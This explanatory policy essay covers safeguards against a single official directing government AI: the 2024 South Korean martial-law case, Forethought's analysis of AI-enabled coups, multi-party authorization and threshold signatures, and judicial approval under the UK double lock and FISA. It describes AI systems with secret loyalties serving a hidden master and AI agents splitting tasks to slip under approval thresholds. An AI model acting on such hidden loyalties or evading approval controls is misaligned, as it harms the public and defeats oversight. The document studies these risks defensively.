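# Institutional safeguards so that no single official can direct government AI

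## Why one official might come to direct government AI

Government AI is any AI system that a public body uses to decide, advise or act, whoever built it. Officials direct it through instructions, which range from a single typed request to a standing setting that shapes all of a system's answers. Most instructions are trivial, but some lead to high-stakes actions, meaning those that can take a person's life, liberty, property or privacy, or affect who holds power. Institutional safeguards keep one official from ordering such an action alone and unseen: approval by a second official or a judge, divided control of the model, limits in statutes and purchasing rules, and records of instructions that watchdogs, legislators and courts can read.

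Governments have always needed many people to carry out a large order, and any of them could obstruct it. If AI systems carry out the order instead, one person may be enough. This is the reason for adapting signatures, warrants and archives, which are much older than computers, to AI.

### How an order travels through a bureaucracy

A president or minister does very little directly. The official states an aim, subordinates turn it into narrower orders, other offices supply what those orders need (vehicles, data, airspace clearance, a legal basis), and people at the bottom carry them out. Anyone along the way can refuse, but more often they stall, ask what the order is for, send it to a lawyer, carry it out halfheartedly or tell someone outside. All of this happened in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024 and in the days after.

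President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27. The constitution lets the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, demand an end to martial law, so Yoon sent soldiers and police to keep it from voting. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told the army to break down the doors and drag people out before enough lawmakers arrived for a vote (ruling translated in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). The Assembly still voted, at 01:02.

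*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) explains the delay. Helicopters carrying troops needed clearance from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. Kim refused three times, including at 22:46, because nobody would say clearly what the flight was for, and the helicopters arrived at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, the legal director of the Army's 1st Corps, advised that the corps's orders were illegal, and the corps sent nobody, though other units did. *The Martial Law Crisis* (The Diplomat, 2025) reports that field commanders received directives as broad as "occupy the National Assembly", with no rules of engagement, which left officers on the spot to decide what to do. The Constitutional Court concluded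 that the quick vote was possible only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties" by soldiers and police.

The verdicts do not support the common account that commanders refused their orders. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years for their part in the operation (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). One of them, Kwak Jong-keun of the Army Special Warfare Command, had told parliament that he consulted his field commanders and then disobeyed the order to break down the door (The Asia Business Daily, *Special Forces Commander Gwak Jong-geun Appears for Court Warrant Hearing*). The court still found that he had played the leading part in sending special forces to the Assembly (최, 2026, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*). The Diplomat praised a brigade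 commander for holding back live ammunition, but in August 2026 a court sentenced the brigade's former commander to ten years (윤, 2026, *내란 도모 못하도록 경종 울려야”… 법원, ‘계엄 가담’ 김현태 징역 12년 선고*).

The generals mostly passed the orders down, and the resistance came mostly from below them and was uneven. All seven members of one command's legal office objected to seizing the National Election Commission's servers, yet soldiers entered the commission's headquarters, took the phones of staff on duty and recorded its computer systems. The need for many people to carry out an order is a check on it, but how strong a check depends on who happens to hold which post.

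### When AI agents do the work

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little or no help. If agents fill the middle of the chain of command, an official can give them an aim, and they will split it into smaller tasks, pull the data, draft the orders and issue them. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 list from the research organisation Forethought, describes how, as AI replaces people in government, nobody remains to refuse an unlawful order or delay carrying it out. The list also counts the friction of a large bureaucracy as a limit on power. That friction slows lawful orders too, so any government has real reasons to want less of it.

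Ten thousand clerks each judge an order for themselves, and some object, whereas ten thousand copies of one AI model with the same settings respond in nearly the same way. Whoever controls those settings has a large say in what that response is. A model can refuse an order, but only if its developers trained it to and nobody has since changed that.

There is also less time to hesitate. Colonel Kim's questions delayed the operation by 40 minutes. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool meant to shorten delays like this, and notes continuing concern about how to govern such agents.

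### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this dependence spreads power around. AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons development could end the dependence. The paper lists three risk factors.

Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce openly obeys one leader. According to the report, this probably won't happen by default, because many people will press for systems that follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to ask for obedience. Designers might train a military system to follow both the law and the commander without deciding which takes priority when they conflict. A government at war could rush such a system into use.

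A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution but works for somebody else. According to the report, the most likely beneficiary is an executive at an AI company, who could have one generation of systems build the secret loyalty into the next. Exclusive access means that a few executives or officials have capabilities that nobody else has. The factors also reinforce one another. For example, a head of state with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army.

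Singular loyalty is the most important way one official might come to direct government AI, because it requires no hidden code or conspiracy. An ordinary design decision about whose instructions take priority would be enough to create it. Exclusive access already has a mild precedent. The 2026 list mentions an executive order that gives parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

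Forethought asks governments to do four things:

- require AI developers to adopt protections against coups, such as audits for secret loyalties, through procurement terms, regulation and legislation;
- build enough technical skill in both the executive and the legislature to oversee the leading AI projects;
- set rules for their own use of AI, under which it serves no partisan interest, military systems come from several providers, and no one person directs enough of them to stage a coup;
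- avoid merging AI development into one central project unless other risks demand it, and spread authority within any such project.

For military command, the report suggests either passing orders through several officers in the usual hierarchy or having several senior officials approve them, possibly with a judicial veto.

The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while taking power, but argues that no government can unilaterally change its contracts with AI companies, and that many people who might seize power are opportunists who will not try unless the chance falls to them. The point about opportunists is more persuasive. Forethought's own later list is more pessimistic about contracts, noting that companies are poorly placed to police government use, partly because the contracts often forbid them to retain any data.

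A head of state can also remove the limits on the office without a coup, by working within the political system. The report calls this "backsliding". Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use in full because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labor would let a leader use these powers in full, but only against opponents, and each case might look lawful on its own. Replacing staff with obedient AI systems would do the most damage in bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

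### Whether the people are still there

The main objection is that this argument assumes AI has replaced government staff, when people still do those jobs. Forethought partly conceded this in April 2025, when it wrote that all three risk factors depended on AI far more capable than the systems of that time, and that both kinds of loyalty mattered only once key institutions had deployed such systems. The strength of the objection therefore depends partly on how far American agencies had gone in deploying AI by late 2026.

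The military has adopted AI fastest, at least in public. According to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI models, and about half a million used generative AI almost every day. Roughly 80,000 personnel used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. Staff had also built 100,000 agents. Much of this is office work. Pentagon officials have used AI to generate reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), which is slightly awkward because Congress uses those reports to oversee the department.

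None of that looks like preparation for a coup. About 1.7 million people have the tools, so access is far from exclusive, and each of them can still refuse to cooperate.

Government uses of AI closer to the use of force are more worrying. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-assisted battlefield software (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Forethought cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude assisted with targeting against Iran. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and the Pentagon is pushing to firm up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines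 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Still, airmen remain involved and some are wary, and making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions (Tucker, 2026, *Will airmen trust AI?*).

Outsiders know little about intelligence agencies. The Pentagon official Harper quoted said that frontier models would spread to the department's secret and top-secret networks, where they could at least be used for intelligence work.

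Civilian agencies are further behind. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) cites a Pennsylvania county that uses risk scores to screen child welfare cases and cities that let AI adjust traffic signals. But Santoro adds that public administration has not fully adopted systems that coordinate decisions across functions, and worries that the people who remain often come in at the end, approving outputs whose aims and weightings someone else set earlier.

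For now, the objection therefore holds for a one-person military coup. It is much weaker for the slower harm, which depends on how many people a particular order needs, and an agency's total staff is a poor guide to that number. Colonel Kim was only one officer, but the helicopters needed airspace clearance from his desk. If software had granted it automatically, they would have landed some 40 minutes sooner that night, even though South Korea would have had just as many soldiers.

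### A hypothetical case

Suppose a senior official tells a government AI system to merge tax, immigration and location data, list the organizers of a protest movement, and open enforcement files on them.

Doing this by hand takes a records custodian at the tax agency, another at the immigration agency, someone to obtain the location data, several analysts, probably a lawyer, and the officers who open the files. Any of them could ask Colonel Kim's question. An AI agent with access to all three sets of data needs one instruction. The official might add that some organizers have broken tax or immigration law. Because that may well be true, the case is harder than a plain order to arrest the opposition.

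A safeguard could apply before the AI carries out an instruction. Under multi-party authorization, the system blocks an action until a set number of separate people approve it. This would deliberately put someone in Kim's position back in the chain of approval. Requiring a judge's approval would add a similar check from outside the agency.

Some safeguards could be built into the AI itself. In a 2026 list, Forethought favors law-following AI, which is trained to obey the law as well as its instructions, and tests of whether models flatter users or give in to pressure. It acknowledges that deciding what a model should refuse is hard, since one that refuses too much is useless. Buying from several providers would keep a single compromised or altered model from reaching every part of government.

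Rules could make the merger unlawful even if the software permits it. According to the list, such rules are weak or missing in the United States. The only rule on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive that the department could rescind at any time, and no specific rule governs general-purpose AI in the military. The list suggests adding rules through the defense and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year.

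Or a safeguard could act afterwards, through an activity record of who instructed the system, what they asked for, what it did and when. The listed proposals would make such logs federal records, have software flag suspicious entries to oversight bodies, protect national security whistleblowers who go to Congress, and strengthen the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies on Congress's behalf. Without such a record, investigators may have to rely on testimony, as in South Korea. *Three commanders who took the stand as witnesses* (Lim, 2025) reports that at Yoon's trial, one commander affirmed receiving an order to arrest lawmakers, one kept silent and one denied it.

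The list of safeguards also includes proposals for people outside government, such as systematic freedom-of-information requests and a coalition of AI researchers pledged to refuse certain work, though it cautions that these may achieve little where the work is classified. It also acknowledges that some of its rules would slow the adoption of AI, which it treats as a serious drawback given foreign rivals. A statute or a log may help the organizers on the official's list in court a year later, but only a refusal, by a person or by the system, keeps the files from being opened.

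## Requiring more than one official to approve an action

Multi-party authorization gives several people the chance to make that refusal. Computer security staff already use a simple version, which NIST, the US standards body, lists in its catalog of security controls as "dual authorization." Each organization chooses certain commands that run only after two authorized people approve them (NIST's entry is reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*). Forethought wants policymakers to work out similar schemes for autonomous weapons and limits on how much autonomous force one person can command.

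### From request to action

Take again the official who wants to merge tax, immigration and location data and list the organizers of a protest movement. Under multi-party authorization, the instruction would go through six steps:

1. The official submits a request that states the exact action, its purpose, its legal basis and the data it needs. An AI agent can draft the request, but a named person has to submit it.
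2. The system classifies the request by fixed rules. For example, any merger of tax records with another agency's data might count as high-stakes, however the official describes it.
3. The system notifies the approvers and shows each of them the same request.
4. Each approver accepts or refuses separately. A k-of-n rule requires k approvals from n possible approvers, so under two-of-three any two of the three are enough.
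5. Once k people have approved, the system releases a credential, a piece of data that works like a key. The tax database stays closed without it.
6. The credential expires after one use or a short time. An official who wants to repeat the merger next month has to start again.

The most important part of a multiple-approval rule is the credential that gives the AI agent access once the officials have approved an action. If the agent already has standing access to the tax database, it can act without anyone's approval, so the database itself must require the credential. The same applies to weapons and payment systems. The credential should also be valid only for the exact text of the request, so that it stops working if someone adds 40 names to the request after the officials have signed.

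Dual authorization can delay an emergency response, and NIST tells organizations to weigh that risk where public safety requires immediate action. The usual solution is an emergency bypass, but this is also the easiest way to evade the rule, so using it should at least alert every approver immediately.

### Threshold signatures

A digital signature depends on a secret number, the private key. Whoever holds the key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public number. If the key to the tax database sits on one server, whoever runs that server can sign without the approvers' consent. A threshold signature removes this weakness by splitting the key into n shares, so that any k holders can produce a valid signature together. A smaller group can't produce one, and learns nothing about the key by pooling its shares.

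The method uses school geometry, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir applied to secrets in 1979. If the secret is 7, it can be hidden in a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 2x. Three officials each get one point on the line, (1, 9), (2, 11) or (3, 13). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One official can't, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Requiring three people takes a parabola instead, because three points are needed to fix one. Real schemes use enormous numbers. Each person produces a partial signature with their share of the key, and software combines the signatures, so nobody ever assembles the whole key. The group should also generate the key jointly, because anyone who created it alone could have kept a copy.

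If k is smaller than n, the scheme also survives lost shares, which are a practical concern even at the top of government. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) recounts that Bill Clinton reportedly lost his nuclear codes for months, and that the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital trash can after the 1981 assassination attempt. A three-of-five scheme would still work after two such losses. But a valid signature proves only that somebody used enough shares, and an aide who looks after three officials' cards can sign for all three.

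### Why software differs from a written policy

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in January 2023, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding, with some categories exempt. The officials approve a type of weapon, not each use of it.

The executive can also waive or revise the rule without Congress, as an expert quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) noted. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the rule (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), with a deadline of 90 days (Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*).

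When software enforces the approval requirement, an official who is one signature short can't open the database, whereas breaking a written rule only brings consequences later, if someone notices and cares. But the official could order an administrator of the software to lower the required number of approvals from three to one. Another NIST control, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, helps a little. Under it, the staff who run access controls should not also run the audit functions, so whoever changes the number can't also erase the evidence. A statute that fixed the number would help more, because it would give the administrator a legal reason to refuse.

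### The arithmetic of approval

The figures in this table are illustrative, not measured. They assume each approver passes a bad order with probability 0.3 and a good order with probability 0.95.

| Rule | Bad orders passed | Good orders passed |
|---|---|---|
| One independent approver | 30% | 95% |
| Two-of-three, independent | 21.6% | 99.3% |
| Three-of-three, independent | 2.7% | 85.7% |
| Two-of-three, 20% chance that all comply | 37.3% | 99.4% |
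| Three-of-three, 20% chance that all comply | 22.2% | 88.6% |
| Three-of-three, same chance, but one approver is an outsider | 8.2% | 87.6% |

If three independent approvers each have a 30% chance of approving a bad order and all three must agree, the order passes with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If only two must agree, the order also passes when exactly two approve. That can happen in three ways, which adds 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 18.9%, for a total of 21.6%. Requiring all three stops far more bad orders, but it also blocks about one good order in seven. That rate seems acceptable for an action nobody can undo, such as a strike, but is probably too high for one that an agency can reverse the next day.

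Enlarging the pool of approvers lets more bad orders through if the number of required approvals stays the same. Under the same assumptions, a three-of-ten rule passes about 62% of bad orders, because the official can ask ten people and needs only three to agree. For the same reason, the system should choose who receives a request, rather than the official making it.

These figures assume that the approvers decide independently. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all three comply because one person appointed them. Requiring all three approvals then lets through 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 22% of bad orders, roughly eight times as many as before. A fourth approver appointed by the same person lowers the figure only to 20.6%, and no number of them can bring it below 20%.

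Replacing one of the three appointees with an outsider reduces the share of bad orders that pass to about 8%, even if the outsider is no more careful than the others. This works only if the outsider's approval is compulsory. If any two of the three can approve an order, the two remaining appointees can pass it without the outsider, and the share stays at 37%.

### Nuclear weapons

The best-known precedent is the two-person rule for US nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and launch officers have to act together to fire a missile. The rule protects against theft, sabotage and a rogue officer, but it does not cover the president's decision to order a launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs no agreement from military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. The president must give codes, but they only confirm who is giving the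 order.

The usual justification for giving the president sole authority to order a nuclear strike is speed. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that a president would have less than ten to decide. But Knight-Boyle shows that the 1945 directive to use the atomic bomb cited the approval of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, and argues that Truman's exclusion from much of the planning probably led him to take control of the weapon that August. On this account, presidential authority began partly as a way to stop subordinates from using the bomb without the president's approval. The two-person rule serves the same purpose at lower levels of the chain of command.

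Neither arrangement protects against misuse by the person at the top, which is the main concern with government AI. An agency that copied the nuclear model would require two technicians to start a system and then let one official direct it. Proposals to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions would also leave the president to decide alone.

Planning is the more useful part of the nuclear system. Military planners prepare strike options long before any crisis, lawyers check them against the law of armed conflict, and the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in approving them. Many people therefore review the options while there is still time to argue. However, the president can ignore these options and ask for something else, which weakens the analogy.

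### Two people to confirm a face

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it (European Commission, *Article 14*). Remote biometric identification means recognizing people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database.

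The EU AI Act's two-person check is less demanding than it sounds. Under *Recital 73*, both people can come from the same organization, one of them can be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record what they did. In practice, the rule may add only a check by one of the operator's close colleagues.

The requirement also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty. In these areas, the requirement does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

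The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July. The Council of the European Union (2026) gives the new date for this category of system as 2 December 2027 and attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. There will be no record of how well the check works until the requirement applies.

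Even a perfect check under Article 14(5) would leave the protest organizers exposed, because two careful officers could correctly confirm that a face in the crowd belongs to an organizer. Multi-party authorization requires a second opinion on the official's instruction rather than on the machine's answer.

### Approval by habit

People tend to rely too much on what a machine recommends, which is known as automation bias. The AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of this bias. Awareness may not be enough to prevent it. Just Security cites reporting that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, often treated its recommendations as though they were human decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that automation bias and short decision windows turn supervision into rubber-stamping.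 These sources are journalism and advocacy, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

An older experiment tested more directly whether a second person helps. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. The crews were just as likely to follow an automated aid when it was wrong, and just as likely to miss problems that it failed to flag. Training reduced the first kind of error but not the second. Simulated flight differs greatly from government work, but the result gives reason to doubt any rule that only adds another person to look at the same screen.

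Requiring three approvals can be less safe than relying on one careful official if approving becomes a habit. For illustration, if a careful official approves 30% of bad orders and habit raises that to 70%, three officials deciding independently would all approve 34% of bad orders. If all three read the same AI-written summary, they may well make the same mistake, which would push the figure higher.

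At least one approver should look at the underlying evidence before seeing the AI's recommendation, and should come from a team that has no stake in the system. NIST suggests rotating approvers to prevent collusion, and rotation probably also makes them less likely to approve requests out of habit. An agency could test approvers with fake requests that should be rejected, and replace those who keep approving them. It also needs to keep the queue short, because someone who sees 200 requests a day will approve most of them without thinking. A rule that classifies every request as high-stakes would therefore make reviews less careful.

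### Targeting in seconds

Approval takes time, which the military is trying to save. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in weeks during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Stanley said the systems had also cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds".

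Even with this many targets, a department of 3 million people could staff all three approval positions. If the strikes were spread evenly over ten weeks and each approver spent ten minutes on each target, each position would have about 186 targets and 31 hours of work a day. Four people per position, or twelve in total, could cover that in eight-hour shifts.

The delay is harder to deal with. But according to Stanley's statement in support of the program, the time needed to synchronize targeting across the Middle East command fell only to hours, from weeks. If coordination still takes hours, there is often time for three signatures on a planned strike, but not when a missile is already on its way.

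For those cases the approvers can act in advance, as the nuclear planners do. They could authorize a class of action, such as shooting down drones that approach a particular base, with limits on place, duration and amount of force. The system could then act within those limits in seconds, but would need fresh approval for anything outside them. Forethought suggests geofencing, which confines a weapon to a set area, as one way to make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opposition. The approvers should include a military lawyer and an officer outside the unit that wants to strike, because that unit will prefer broad limits, and if the limits are broad enough, the approval no longer restricts anything.

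Most high-stakes actions at home, such as acting on an enforcement file about a protest organizer, are not urgent and can wait a few days for a second official's approval. Some officials will object that any such delay intrudes on the president's constitutional powers. Whether or not that objection has merit in war, it is weak for domestic actions that are not urgent.

### Splitting a large action into small ones

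Any approval threshold creates an incentive to split large requests into smaller ones that fall below it. If merging more than 1,000 people's records requires three approvals, an official can request 900 on Monday and another 900 on Tuesday. Or the official can have one AI agent fetch the tax data, another the immigration data and a third the location data, then combine the results in a spreadsheet. None of these requests looks serious by itself. Splitting can also happen by accident, because AI agents normally break tasks into smaller ones.

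The system should therefore add up related requests over time and classify the total. It should group requests by the people affected as well as by the official making them, or ten officials could each request a tenth of the same action. Similarly, NIST's guidance on separation of duties advises organizations to consider all their systems together, because violations can span several. That is difficult when the tax and immigration agencies keep separate systems, and a tool with access to every request in both would itself need strict controls.

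Rotating all the approvers makes it harder to notice when an official splits a large request into smaller ones, because an approver who started this week won't recognize the fourth part of a request that began last month. One solution is to rotate two of the three approvers and keep the third in place, with access to all related requests, including those below the approval threshold. The official making the requests should have no say in who holds that third post.

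### Approvers who share a boss

The three officials who must approve a weapon under the Pentagon's directive work in the same department, and the president nominates all of them. Their different expertise helps them catch a badly designed weapon, but it is less useful if the president wants the weapon for a bad reason.

People who share a boss don't always give in to pressure. The South Korean military lawyers who objected to seizing the election servers all worked in one office. But the operation didn't need their approval. A rule that required one lawyer's signature would have given their objection some force.

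The standard advice in government computing is to divide duties between groups. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, notes that organizations often do this to ensure independence. The division works well against a dishonest clerk, whose colleagues in another office have no reason to go along, but badly against the head of the agency, who is in charge of both offices.

Whether an approver is independent depends on who makes the request. If a mid-level official makes it, an approver in another division is probably independent enough. If the head of an agency makes it, at least one required approver should be someone the agency head cannot appoint, promote or dismiss. If the president makes it, hardly anyone in the executive branch meets that test, so the approver may have to be a judge.

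## Approval by judges and other outside bodies

Judges already approve some of the most secret government activities, mostly surveillance. Britain and the United States publish figures on how often judges refuse approval, and the United States also has a long record of what went wrong when a court approved a program's rules and left officials to apply them in each case. That record is directly relevant to AI because an official can use one instruction to make an AI system act on thousands of people.

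### One warrant under the double lock

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created the double lock, which requires both a minister's decision and a judge's approval for an intrusive warrant. The double lock covers the act's most intrusive powers, according to a government statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). If MI5, the domestic security service, suspected a protest organizer of planning sabotage and wanted to read the organizer's messages, it would need a minister and a judge to approve the warrant.

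An MI5 officer drafts a warrant application that identifies the target and explains what MI5 expects to learn. The Home Secretary then decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. It is necessary only if it serves national security, the prevention or detection of serious crime, or the country's economic well-being where that is relevant to national security. It is proportionate if the intrusion is not excessive for what MI5 hopes to gain, and the Home Secretary has to consider whether MI5 could reasonably get the information another way.

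If the Home Secretary agrees, the file goes to a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, which broadly means asking whether the minister's conclusion was lawful and reasonable, not whether the commissioner would have made the same choice. British judges do, however, examine proportionality more closely when privacy is at stake. The warrant takes effect once the commissioner approves it and normally lasts six months.

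A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who heads the system, to decide the matter again. If that judge also refuses, the act provides no further appeal. The organizer is not told about any part of this process.

In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant immediately, and a commissioner must decide whether to approve it by the end of the third working day afterwards. Over Easter, this can take a full week. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and MI5 must stop acting under it as soon as it reasonably can. The commissioner can also order MI5 to destroy what it collected.

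The act requires a third approval, from the prime minister, to obtain the messages of members of Parliament. This protects the opposition from an overreaching Home Secretary, but if the prime minister instigated the request, the judge is the only one of the three approvers outside the government.

### Thirteen refusals

The commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, the latest year with published figures, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

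| Power | Applications considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a target's communications | 3,059 | 1 |
| Hacking a target's devices | 3,036 | 8 |
| Intrusive surveillance, such as a bug in a home | 515 | 0 |
| Holding large datasets about many people | 159 | 1 |
| Keeping material covered by lawyer-client privilege | 144 | 3 |

That is about one refusal in 680 applications for interception and hacking combined. Refusals were also rare in 2023, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025). The commissioners asked for clarification in another 93 cases in 2024, and most of those applicants then got approval by adding information or revising the request.

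The urgent procedure accounted for 9% of the interception warrants that year and 19% of the hacking warrants. These shares don't prove abuse, since some investigations are urgent, but IPCO has complained that public bodies increasingly give their requests for communications data (records of who contacted whom and when) a priority grade meant only for urgent needs. IPCO's staff, rather than judges, decide most of the several hundred thousand communications data requests made each year. This kind of outside approval costs less than approval by judges, and it may suit the less intrusive uses of AI.

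The commissioners have more legal than financial independence from ministers. The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants, also sets IPCO's budget, and cut it by about 4% for 2025/26 even though demand was rising. The commissioners also rely on the government for information. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary denied the commissioner access to certain documents, and the government released them only in September 2024, after the commissioner challenged the decision.

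### The American surveillance court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Chief Justice picks its eleven members from among serving federal judges. The government normally needs an individual order from the court to monitor someone inside the United States. The attorney general must first approve the application, and a judge must then find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone, account or place in question. If the judge refuses, the government can appeal to a three-judge court of review and then to the Supreme Court.

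In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance before a court order exists, but has to tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance stops and the government generally can't use what it learned.

Individual orders covered an estimated 606 targets in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Only 49 of the targets were "U.S. persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. The court sometimes refuses a whole method. In January 2025 it rejected a classified surveillance technique that the FBI wanted to use, because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or facilities involved. ODNI (2025) released the redacted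 opinion six months later.

### One approval for 350,000 targets

Under Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, the court approves a whole program. Each year the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification that describes the kinds of intelligence the agencies want and sets rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what they collect. If the rules satisfy the statute and the Constitution, the court approves them for up to a year. The government then needs no court approval for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Each target must be a foreigner whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025.

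Messages that Americans send to those targets also go into the database, and the FBI can search it for an American's name without a warrant. Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff ran more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The court called the violations "persistent and widespread". Staff looked up Black Lives Matter protesters, people who took part in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, donors to a congressional campaign, journalists and members of Congress.

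The court had approved the rules that FBI staff broke. Justice Department reviewers later found many of the violations and reported them to the court, whose declassified opinions made them public in 2023. So judicial approval of the rules did not prevent the searches, but the court's continuing supervision helped expose them.

After that, searches for Americans fell sharply. The FBI counted 119,383 in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The number dropped to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, Newsday (2025) reported, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. A law passed in April 2024 requires FBI staff to write down a reason and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before each search. It also requires the Justice Department to audit every search within 180 days. But more than half of the decline came before that law, which partly put into law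 changes the FBI had already made. Exposure probably caused much of the decline, though a lower count doesn't prove that the remaining searches are proper.

### Expired but still running

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Collection continues because the transition rules keep existing orders in force until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March. This allows the agencies to continue collecting until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual order for each target after that date.

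In November the attorney general and two intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a push to do so through the annual defense bill before a new Congress takes over. By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it. The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans. A warrant requirement failed in the House by a single vote in 2024.

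Support for renewal also depended on who would run the program. According to Sledge, Democratic support collapsed for a time after President Trump briefly put Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, in charge of ODNI. The head of ODNI is one of the two officials who sign the yearly certification. A judge's approval of the rules evidently didn't reassure these lawmakers about the person applying them.

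They also had to debate without seeing the court's latest reasoning. In April, senior senators asked for the March opinion to inform the debate (The American Prospect, 2026), but the government still had not published it by early December. The executive may also be able to bypass the court. Two Republican committee chairs have urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorizing surveillance to fill the gap.

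### Rubber stamp or deterrent

Critics of these systems point to the low refusal rates and call the judges a rubber stamp. Defenders reply that agencies know a judge will read each application, so they prepare it carefully and drop the weak ones. Refusals would be rare under either account, so the refusal rate alone can't show which is right.

The American figures are more informative because the government has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025, and the court modified only eight of the orders proposed in them. But by the courts' own count, the court received 257 drafts, of which it granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. It therefore did not grant 39% of the drafts as proposed, and the figures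 for final applications alone understate how often it intervenes.

Judge James Boasberg, a former member of the court, has rejected the charge that it is a rubber stamp, saying that about 20% of applications are modified. According to Law360, he said that judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, and not the target's wife, will be using a computer. In February 2025 the court rejected a new Section 702 certification aimed at the drug trade because two agencies' rules did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans. The government amended the rules and won approval in April, after a delay of seven weeks.

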